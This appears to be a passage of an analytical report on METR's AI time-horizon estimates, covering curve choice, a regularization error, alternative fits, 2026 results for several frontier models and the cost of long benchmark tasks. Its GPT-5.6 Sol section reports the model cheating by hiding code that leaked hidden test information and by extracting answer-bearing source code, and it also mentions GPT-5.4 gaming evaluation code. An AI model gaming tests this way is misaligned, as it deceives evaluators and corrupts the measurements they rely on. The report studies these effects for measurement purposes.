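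One miss in seven is more surprising here than it would be with independent samples, because the suites share most of their tasks and the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow. Part of the drop may be due to the new software, since GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks when METR switched to Inspect. If the added tasks also differ slightly in difficulty, as METR suspects, the bootstrap intervals could not have accounted for that difference, because they were computed by resampling only the old tasks.

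## How much does the estimate depend on the curve that is fitted?

METR fits the same kind of curve to every bootstrap sample, so its error ranges can't show how much a different curve would change the estimated horizon. The choice of curve makes little difference for most models. But for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon on METR's chart in March 2026, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to about a third, from 12 hours to about 8.

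### How very short tasks can move a 12-hour horizon

The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope, so its two ends can't move independently. Under its formula, the 80% horizon times the 20% horizon always equals the square of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, the 50% horizon about 12 hours and the 20% horizon about 120 hours. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so the 120-hour figure is extrapolated by symmetry from the left half of the curve. Conversely, a model that gets better at tasks around its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR pointed out in January.

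The shortest tasks, at the left end of the curve, have a lot of influence on the fit. The fit finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and a failure on a task with predicted success p adds −ln(1 − p) to the misfit. That is 0.69 if the curve predicted 50% and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%, so one failure at 99.9% counts as much as ten at 50%. The logistic curve's predicted success rate approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but AI models do sometimes fail very easy tasks. The fit can only account for those failures by flattening the whole curve.

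METR showed the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to somewhere between 0.9 and 1. The new curve is higher than the old one for tasks under five or six hours and lower for longer tasks. It predicts about 89% success at one hour instead of 82%, and about 28% at 24 hours instead of 40%. The data on long tasks had not changed. Three of the twelve hours came from failures on tasks that take a person under 15 minutes.

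The same change substantially affected the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. Weaker models fail many long tasks, and those failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, whatever happens at the short end.

The failures that matter are probably on tasks that take 1 to 15 minutes, because METR found that dropping all the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, changes horizons by less than 10%. Some of these failures may be due to broken or unfair tasks rather than the model. In its January note, METR warned that such tasks could cap every model's score at 98%, which would make a 99% horizon impossible to measure. In the standard fit, a broken five-minute task would also lengthen the strongest model's 50% horizon.

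### The mistake METR corrected in March

Until 3 March 2026, METR's curves were flatter than they should have been for another reason. Instead of simply looking for the most probable curve, the software maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve explains the results, and β is the slope. Statisticians call a term like the second one regularization, and they use it to stop a fit from chasing noise with extreme values. Here it penalised steep slopes, so a steeper curve won only if it explained the results better by more than the extra penalty. METR later described pulling the slopes towards zero as not well motivated.

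A flatter slope lengthens the estimated horizon of a strong model and shortens that of a weak one. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the curve at lengths below its horizon. Suppose they put the curve at 80% success on two-hour tasks. It then falls to 50% at 8 hours with a slope of 1, and at 11 hours with a slope of 0.8. A weak model fails most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the curve at lengths above its horizon. A flatter curve rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 50% at a shorter length. For models in between, the two effects roughly cancel.

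The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the penalty had raised them by up to 25%. The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons for nearly all models. It is still in the software, but METR has set C to 100,000, so it no longer has any practical effect.

Finding one mistake made METR look for other choices that might matter as much, and it refitted the data in eleven other ways.

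### Other curves

The simplest alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives every model the same slope. METR reasoned that it might make sense to pull the slopes towards their average, even if pulling them towards zero did not, because a slope fitted to one model's results is noisy. As METR strengthened this pull, predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving until all the slopes were equal.

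Several other versions make the fit less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the model always has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failing. METR took the idea from research on people, who fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another version replaces the logistic function with a Cauchy curve:

f(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

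The Cauchy curve has thick tails, so it approaches 0% and 100% very slowly. At x = 7, it predicts one failure in 22 attempts, while the logistic curve predicts one in about 1,100. A third approach keeps the logistic curve but minimises squared errors. A failure on a task with a 99.9% predicted chance of success then counts four times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance, instead of ten times as much.

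METR also tried a version in which all of a model's runs on one task share a success rate that can differ from the curve's prediction. If a model fails the same easy task eight times, this version doesn't count the failures as eight independent pieces of evidence.

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failure as a death that becomes more likely the longer the task goes on. The chance of surviving a task of length t, and so completing it, is

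success probability = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

where τ sets the scale and k the shape. A Weibull curve can be drawn with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the standard fit for Opus 4.6. The two curves then stay within three percentage points of each other at every length from one second to 30 hours. At 120 hours the logistic curve predicts 20% success and the Weibull curve about 12%. TH1.1 can't show which is closer to the truth, because it has no tasks in the range where they differ.

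With k = 1, the Weibull curve is exponential decay, so each extra hour of task length multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares this curve with METR's logistic curve on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves gave similar rankings of AI models and time horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form" and warns against reading it as an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

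The last group, non-parametric methods, assumes no formula for the curve. METR tried a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, a smoothed local fit called LOESS, and two methods that require only that success never rises with length. An advantage of these methods is that easy tasks hardly affect the estimate at 12 hours, but they also have little data at that length. When METR added random noise to the task lengths, some of the LOESS curves for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, so they gave no 50% horizon.

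Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. The table shows four of these methods. The figures marked "about" are back-calculated from METR's noise-corrected horizons and the percentage changes it reported.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
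| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |

The cap makes little difference, probably because its 0.5% failure rate is lower than the roughly 2% that the standard curve for Opus 4.6 already allows for on one-minute tasks. Sharing the slope across models changes the estimate far more. The figures imply a common slope of about 0.84, much steeper than the 0.6 fitted to Opus 4.6 alone.

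### Which curve predicts best?

METR compared the methods by how well they predicted results that weren't used in the fit. For each model and each task family, it fitted the curve without that model's runs on that family, predicted the results of those runs, and measured the error. It left out whole families because tasks within a family are so alike that the result on one would reveal the results on the others.

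The logistic curve with one slope shared by all models had the smallest error on both of METR's measures, squared error and likelihood. The Weibull curve, LOESS and most of the other logistic versions, including the standard one, came next, with about equal errors. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

That is a good reason to prefer 8 hours to 12, but not a conclusive one. The test averages over all models, and most of them are much weaker than Opus 4.6. If the strongest models have flatter curves, a shared slope could predict better on average and still underestimate Opus 4.6's time horizon. The task families left out contain no task above 30 hours, so a curve can perform best on the test and still be badly wrong about longer tasks.

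The errors in task lengths make the lower figure more plausible. When METR roughly corrected for these errors, both estimates came to just under 8 hours, so at least part of the unusual flatness of Opus 4.6's own curve may come from badly measured task lengths.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In its January note, METR said it would be better to use a spline, a more flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can each bend differently. But it also said the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. METR later fitted a separate spline to each model, which did no better than the shared-slope logistic.

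Nguyen and Fithian got round the shortage by fitting one spline to 26 AI models at once. Their first model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t)

where α is an AI's ability, β is a slope shared by all of them, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic curve, which they use as their baseline because it beat METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

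The second model uses item-response theory, which was developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. It starts with the difficulty that f predicts from a task's length, then adjusts it for the task's family and for the task itself, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The model also allows for the tendency of repeated runs of a task to give the same result. If runs were independent, an AI would be expected to get the same result on every run of a task in about 60% of cases, but in the data it did so in 83%.

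The fitted f is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models, even though some take people fifteen times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the two models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both models did better than the baseline on all 12 measures, but the gain came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which were mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these AIs, the new 50% horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For most individual AIs, the evidence is too weak to say that the new curves predict better.

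For the strongest AIs, the baseline and the two new curves nearly coincide. This is reassuring about the bend, because the flat stretch evidently has little effect on frontier horizons. It is weaker evidence on whether the horizon for Opus 4.6 is 8 or 12 hours, since all three curves use a slope shared by all the AIs. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's published horizons as close to those of their baseline, which is true on a chart that spans several orders of magnitude, but the difference for Opus 4.6 is more than three hours.

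They also found that METR's horizons track the ability scores from their second model almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than they track that model's own time horizons. They suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability on the suite and expressing it in hours. METR's experiment with the easy tasks is consistent with this, because failures at five-minute tasks should affect a general ability score but not an estimate about 12-hour tasks.

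### What the diagnostic plots can show about longer tasks

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside any time horizon. The first shows each task's human time and its estimated difficulty for AI models, with the fitted curve f drawn through the points. Human time predicts difficulty well where f is steep compared with the scatter of the points. Where f is flat, a longer horizon may reflect little real progress. The second plot shows the predicted success rate at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for successive AI releases. If the lines for two lengths are close together, tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI models.

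f may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattened there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in ability could take a model from a 30-hour to a 200-hour horizon. If it steepened, horizons could stall even as models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian show a hypothetical example with such bends beyond one day and point out that checks on a straight-line model wouldn't detect them. Their plots would reveal the bends, but only after someone had built the longer tasks and run AI models on them.

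The plots may be misleading even for tasks between 8 and 30 hours, because Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given, and most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths. Errors in those lengths could make f look flatter at the top than it is, or hide a real bend.

### Why the 80% horizon depends more on the model

Moss's February 2026 post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of all tasks of that length. The two definitions agree at 50%, but Moss found that they differ by roughly a factor of ten at 80%.

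Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing a typical task of some length, but its odds are 20 times better than that on half the tasks of that length and 20 times worse on the other half. It passes 95% of the first half and 5% of the second, for an average of 50%. If its chance on the typical task is instead 80%, it passes 99% and 17% of the two halves, for an average of only 58%. The tasks would have to be much shorter for the model to pass 80% of them overall.

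Moss used the second definition to estimate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes, and argued that METR's figures were far too high. METR staff replied that their method is already closer to the second definition, because they fit the logistic curve to all the tasks of each length, both hard and easy. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that the method matches the second definition.

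A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He thought Moss's were so short partly because Moss had included tasks with estimated lengths when working out how much difficulty varies. An error in a task's length then looks like a difference in its difficulty. The twofold spread among METR's own curves probably understates the uncertainty, since one careful model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's and another gave horizons less than a tenth as long.

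### Does the choice of tasks matter more?

METR concluded that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and for most models this is clearly right. The bootstrap intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks, often extend a factor of two in each direction, and the estimates from alternative curves generally fall inside them. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 alone changed METR's estimates for GPT-5 and one version of GPT-4 by more than half.

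For Opus 4.6, the two effects are closer in size. Removing the public tasks lowers its horizon by 40%, and sharing the slope lowers it by about 30%. Doing both gives a horizon of about 5 hours 45 minutes, less than half of METR's published figure, without any correction for noisy task lengths.

The choice of tasks could move the estimate either way, because another suite of the same kind might turn out easier or harder. The alternative curves, by contrast, mostly lower the 50% horizons of strong models and raise their 80% horizons. A wide interval around 12 hours can contain 8 hours and still be centred too high, and adding 200 tasks of the same lengths wouldn't correct that.

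Longer tasks would help with both problems. If Opus 4.6 failed many of them, any reasonable curve would have to cross 50% near the same point.

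## What do the 2026 readings at the top of the suite show?

AI models began to reach the top of TH1.1 in the first half of 2026, and METR lacked longer tasks to add. By the end of June it had published results for three of these models: Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol has three estimates because it often cheated, and its time horizon depends on how METR counts the runs in which it did.

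| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (after the March correction) | 20 February | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 26 June | about 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 26 June | about 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | about 880 |
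| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | 26 June | over 270 h | none given | – |

### Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours

METR first estimated about 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to 12 in its March correction. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) highlighted the interval of 5 to 66 hours around that figure in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. David Rein, also at METR, wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

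The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures. One of the hardest tasks takes people about 30 hours and requires the agent to fix a four-wheeled robot's control algorithm so that the robot follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip.

The lower limit of 5 hours is the most dependable part of the result, because the suite has many tasks of about that length or shorter. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the fitted curve.

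Opus 4.6's horizon was also about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that it is hard to say by how much. That seems right, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to a little over 8 hours if all models share one slope. If GPT-5.2's estimate stayed at about 6 hours, Opus 4.6 would be ahead by about 40% instead of 100%.

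### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour notice

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The same day, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The suite has only five tasks that long, so METR does not give precise measurements in that range. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR placed Mythos "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". The new tasks came in November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported results on METR's second suite.

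METR's "at least 16 hours" means that its best estimate is 16 hours or more, in a range where METR doesn't trust the exact number. The data support a minimum of only 8.5 hours, the lower end of the 95% interval, and even that could be too high because the interval ignores errors in the task lengths.

Figures below the notice's 16-hour threshold can also be unreliable. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate depended heavily on the choice of curve and on a handful of tasks, and most of its interval lies above 16 hours. The upper limits for both models are in the range that METR calls unreliable.

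The interval for Mythos is nevertheless much narrower than the one for Opus 4.6. Its upper limit is 6.5 times its lower limit, compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6. The likely cause is the slope of the fitted curve rather than better measurement, which is the usual reason for a narrower interval.

Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. If its fitted 50% horizon is about 16 hours, the slope is about 0.84, much steeper than the 0.6 for Opus 4.6. On a steeper curve, the success rate changes more with task length, so the same uncertainty about the success rate leaves less uncertainty about the horizon. In logarithms, the spread in the horizon equals the spread in the log-odds of success divided by the slope. If Opus 4.6 had the same uncertainty about its success rates but a slope of 0.84, its upper limit would be about 6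 times its lower limit instead of 13. The steeper slope alone could account for Mythos's narrower interval. The match is approximate, because the fitted 50% horizon may be longer than 16 hours, which would make the slope a little lower.

The curve for Mythos is steeper partly because Mythos is more reliable on short tasks. With these numbers, the curve predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6. METR has many tasks of around an hour, so this improvement is probably real, but it is weak evidence of how Mythos would do on a 40-hour task. The improvement still narrows the interval, because every bootstrap refit assumes the same logistic formula holds from one second to 30 hours and beyond.

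METR has less data around Mythos's estimate than around Opus 4.6's. The suite has 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours, on either side of Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. Mythos's curve crosses 50% at the edge of the five longest tasks or beyond them. METR therefore knows less about where Mythos's success rate actually falls to 50%, even though its confidence interval is narrower.

Mythos is probably ahead of Opus 4.6. Their intervals overlap almost completely and, taken separately, would allow Mythos's horizon to be anywhere from an eighth to eleven times as long as Opus 4.6's. But both models attempted the same tasks, which in practice rules out most of these combinations of values, and Mythos also has the longer 80% horizon.

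Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 depends on the success rate. At 50%, its horizon is at least a third longer, based on figures of 16 and 12 hours. At 80%, it is more than two and a half times as long, at 3 hours 6 minutes compared with about 1 hour 10 minutes. Neither ratio is precise, so saying that Mythos can do tasks twice as long would be a guess.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three horizons from one set of runs

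METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before OpenAI released it and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with ReAct, a scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task that let the model submit intermediate answers and see their scores, Sol hid code in its submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

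METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The invented suite from earlier, with five 20-hour tasks and twenty 2-hour tasks, shows how a few cheating runs can change a horizon estimate so much. Suppose a model honestly passes 17 of the 2-hour tasks and two of the 20-hour tasks, and cheats on the other three 20-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 24 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 60 hours if we drop the three tasks, and about 110 hours if cheating counts as success.

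If the slope can vary, as it does in METR's fits, the last two cases have no 50% horizon. In both, the model succeeds on every 20-hour task but only 85% of the 2-hour tasks, so the best-fitting curve rises with task length and never falls to 50%. TH1.1 has enough other tasks to prevent a rising curve for Sol, but the same effect still pushes its estimate far beyond the length of the longest task.

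Three more passes raise the horizon by a smaller factor for a weaker model. In the invented suite, a model that passes 9 of the 25 tasks has a horizon of about 1.1 hours, and three more passes raise it to about 2.7 hours, a factor of 2.4 compared with 4.5 for the strong model. The weaker model still has many failures after three more passes, while the strong model had only three failures on long tasks before the change.

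Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also requires assuming that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If Sol cheated mostly when it couldn't find an honest solution, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is.

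GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, showed a smaller version of the same problem earlier in the year. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item by Smith labelled as AI-generated, gives it a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours if exploits count. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, compared with about 24 times for Sol. The gap may be smaller partly because both of GPT-5.4's figures are below 16 hours, where METR has more tasks, and partly because Sol cheated more often.

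The right rule depends on what someone wants to know. Someone who wants to hand work to Sol can't use a faked solution, so counting it as a failure makes sense. But someone who wants to know what Sol can do can't assume that it would have failed an honest attempt. Under METR's usual rule, a model that often cheats gets a shorter horizon than an equally capable model that follows the instructions. Counting cheating as success mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to fool the scoring program.

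The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on how much cheating METR caught. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs. Any cheating they miss counts as a pass and lengthens the horizon. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so stricter instructions might have changed the result without changing the model's ability. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't account for these effects, because the bootstrap starts after the reviewers have marked every run.

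Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* described the 11.3-hour result as roughly on par with Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Mythos. This describes the scores fairly under METR's usual rule, but it is a poor basis for ranking the models' abilities, since discarding the cheating runs would put Sol well above Opus 4.6. At most, the result suggests that Sol can do tasks of about 5 hours half the time without cheating, if METR caught most of the cheating.

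METR instead based its overall assessment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development. This was a sensible response to a broken measurement, but it made METR more dependent on figures from the company whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

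### Does the 80% horizon still work?

The Mythos result alarmed many people on Twitter. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph, meaning that it could no longer show the limits of what AI models can do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called this worry a red herring. He accepted that Mythos had basically solved METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, but argued that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and even more at 95%.

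Marcus's argument is strong at the 80% threshold. Mythos's 80% horizon of about 3 hours is well inside the suite's range, since at least 31 tasks are longer, and a model with that horizon should fail many of them. METR can therefore estimate the 80% horizon using tasks both shorter and longer than it, which it cannot do for Mythos's 50% horizon.

But METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same fitted horizon and slope as the 50% horizon, so a mistake in the curve affects both. METR's January note calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The alternative curves that METR (2026) tried in March moved some 80% horizons even further than the 50% ones. Leaving out the public tasks also generally changed the 80% horizons more, and most recent models did somewhat worse without those tasks.

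The 80% horizon is more credible if METR can find it without the logistic formula, as it did for Opus 4.6. It used LOESS, a smoothed local fit that sometimes gave no 50% horizon during the correction for noisy task lengths. At 80%, LOESS gave 1 hour 23 minutes. After the same correction, four versions of the fitted curve gave between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. METR has not published this comparison for Mythos, but the Opus 4.6 result suggests that a suite can still measure an 80% horizon when it can no longer measure a 50% one.

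The 80% figure is still imprecise. Across all these methods, with and without the public tasks, the corrected 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1 hour 1 minute to 1 hour 30 minutes. The corrected 50% horizons, leaving out LOESS, ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. In both cases the longest is about one and a half times the shortest. The advantage of the 80% horizon is that METR has tasks to check it against.

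Marcus's argument is weaker at 95%. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.84, the formula gives Mythos a 95% horizon of about half an hour, so in principle it has much room to improve. But METR could hardly measure that improvement. A model fails only one run in 20 at its 95% horizon, so a few broken tasks or unusual failures would largely determine the result. For 99%, the January note estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the 228 in the whole suite. Marcus acknowledges that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

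METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is plausible over several years but less helpful for comparing two models. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, the 80% horizon grew by much more than the published minimum at 50%.

Wildeford and Marcus also asked different questions. Wildeford wanted to know how difficult a task the best models can do at all, which an 80% horizon of 3 hours doesn't measure. Marcus was mainly interested in reliability, which he considers the central problem with generative AI. He also objected that METR's tasks cover only software work and last a day or two at most, while software engineers may oversee projects for months or years.

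A reader of Marcus's post explained why both the 50% and 80% horizons matter. A model that succeeds half the time is very useful to a researcher who checks every result and can discard the failures. The 50% horizon is the relevant one for that researcher, but TH1.1 can no longer measure it for Mythos. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a much higher success rate, so the 80% horizon is closer to what matters, though still too lenient.

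The 80% horizon will eventually reach the same limit. It would take a little over two more doublings to go from 3 hours to 16, where only five tasks remain. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five about one time in three. METR would then have no failures at that length to show where the model's success rate begins to fall.

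## How are multi-day tasks built and timed, and how many are needed?

To build a multi-day task, METR has to choose a project, write instructions, program a way to score the result, pay experts to attempt it, and give AI agents a large enough budget to do it. Every step gets harder as the task gets longer. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said creating tasks was still more expensive and difficult than timing people on them, though he expected timing to become the larger cost at some point.

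### Choosing a project

A long task has to be a single project that several people couldn't split between them, which rules out many large jobs. Many of the remaining jobs have features that METR's tasks leave out. Kwa and colleagues list working or competing with others, environments that change on their own, tight limits on resources, and single mistakes that spoil the result. METR avoided tasks with that last feature partly to save money, because one mistake could waste an attempt it was paying for. A week of programming usually has some of these features, while an hour often has none, so week-long tasks without them are less typical of real work than hour-long ones.

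A task also has to stay difficult long enough to be worth building. In its January note, METR said it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If horizons double every four months, a rate Rein considered possible, they grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. If the horizon starts at 12 hours, METR would need tasks of roughly 100 to 770 hours.

METR can write a project from scratch or adapt one that somebody has already done. Rein sees an advantage in existing work because it gives more confidence that a task is realistic, but METR still has to move it into its own testing software.

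METR has also offered to pay outsiders for tasks. In *Bounty*, its call for submissions, it was concerned about agents that could carry out many kinds of multi-day expert projects. It wanted task difficulty to be spread fairly evenly so that it could extrapolate from gradual increases in success. TH1.1 fell well short of that even spread at the long end.

### Writing instructions for a newcomer

The instructions for an HCAST task usually range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and they have to be enough for someone who has never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on many 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25–75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

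Missing background knowledge matters more on longer projects, while reading time matters less. In METR's small test on problems from its own code, a maintainer fixed one problem in 20 minutes and got full marks. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the fix still needed changes before METR could use it. A multi-day project depends on more background knowledge, all of which the task's author has to write down. A newcomer may not discover an omission until the second or third day.

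METR had a person complete every task in TH1 at least once to check that it was possible. This was often a staff member whose time did not count as a baseline. For a 40-hour task, this check takes a working week, and METR may have to repeat part of the check whenever it changes the instructions.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less instruction than METR does. Each of its 130 tasks, written by professionals in healthcare and finance, starts with a brief request, and the agent has to work out what the client needs, which documents matter and whether the request rests on a false premise. Some agents accepted premises that the documents contradicted. Brief requests are closer to how professionals receive work, but they make failures harder to interpret, because an agent can do the analysis well and still fail by misunderstanding the request. METR's tasks, with their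 fuller instructions, mostly test whether the agent can do the work.

### Scoring the result

Each HCAST task comes with a program that scores the result. The program has to accept every correct solution and reject every shortcut, and both become harder as the project grows. A short script that converts a file has one right output, but a week-long project can have many good solutions. To make these solutions comparable, the task's author has to prescribe a format, which leaves the agent fewer decisions. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring makes their tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement.

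Shortcuts are hard to rule out even in an eight-hour task. One RE-Bench task requires building a language model without certain functions of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. AI models sometimes used the forbidden functions indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could catch. Kwa and colleagues say this made no meaningful difference to their results, but METR later could not produce a robust time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

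AI companies also train their models on tasks that a program can score, so the models may have practised on tasks much like METR's. In its January note, METR concludes that it can fully avoid overestimating real-world performance only by making its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, and says this is hard to do.

### Finding and paying experts

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues counted 558 attempts by experts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 (51%) were successful. The success rate on the SWAA tasks was 95%. Because SWAA tasks take only seconds, nearly all of the 2,529 hours of baselines went into the 558 longer attempts, at about four and a half hours per attempt and almost nine hours per success.

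Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so those hours would have cost at least $126,000. Rein estimated that the HCAST baselines alone cost tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands.

The cost of a successful baseline rises faster than the length of the task, because people fail long tasks more often. Kwa and colleagues fitted their success curve to the human attempts and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. METR would need a different scheme for a 24-hour task, since few people could finish it within 8 paid hours.

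According to Lee, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that METR could find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. Rein adds that long tasks tend to need more specialised experts, who charge more.

### Running the agents

An agent that runs out of budget fails the task even if it could have finished with more, so longer tasks need larger budgets. Many software benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per run. The most thorough published example of larger budgets is Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR in which agents rebuild whole programs. On one of its largest tasks, an AI model worked for 19 days without human help, which cost $2,600. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 7 days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

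Other benchmarks of long tasks give agents much less time. *BixBench3* (2026), a paper on biology tasks, describes SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 software projects that would each take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents had 2 to 10 hours and used 27 million tokens on average. Agents usually work faster than people, so these limits may be enough, but a failure after 10 hours on a 400-hour project is hard to interpret because the agent might have succeeded with more time.

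More time does not always help agents. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, gave them up to 36 hours to reproduce machine learning papers, but their performance mostly levelled off after the first hour. Newer models seem to use long runs better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild one of the MirrorCode programs almost perfectly.

Long runs also slow down testing. On its current suite, METR could in theory finish about 1,000 runs in a day, but breakdowns and faulty tasks usually stretch an evaluation to at least one or two weeks. If a 19-day run breaks down near the end and has to start again, that alone delays the evaluation by more than two weeks.

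### How many 24-hour tasks would METR need?

Suppose METR knows that one model has a 12-hour horizon and wants to test whether a new model has reached 24 hours. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, the first model should pass 39.75% of 24-hour tasks and a 24-hour model should pass 50%. The usual formula for the number of tasks needed to detect such a difference is

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

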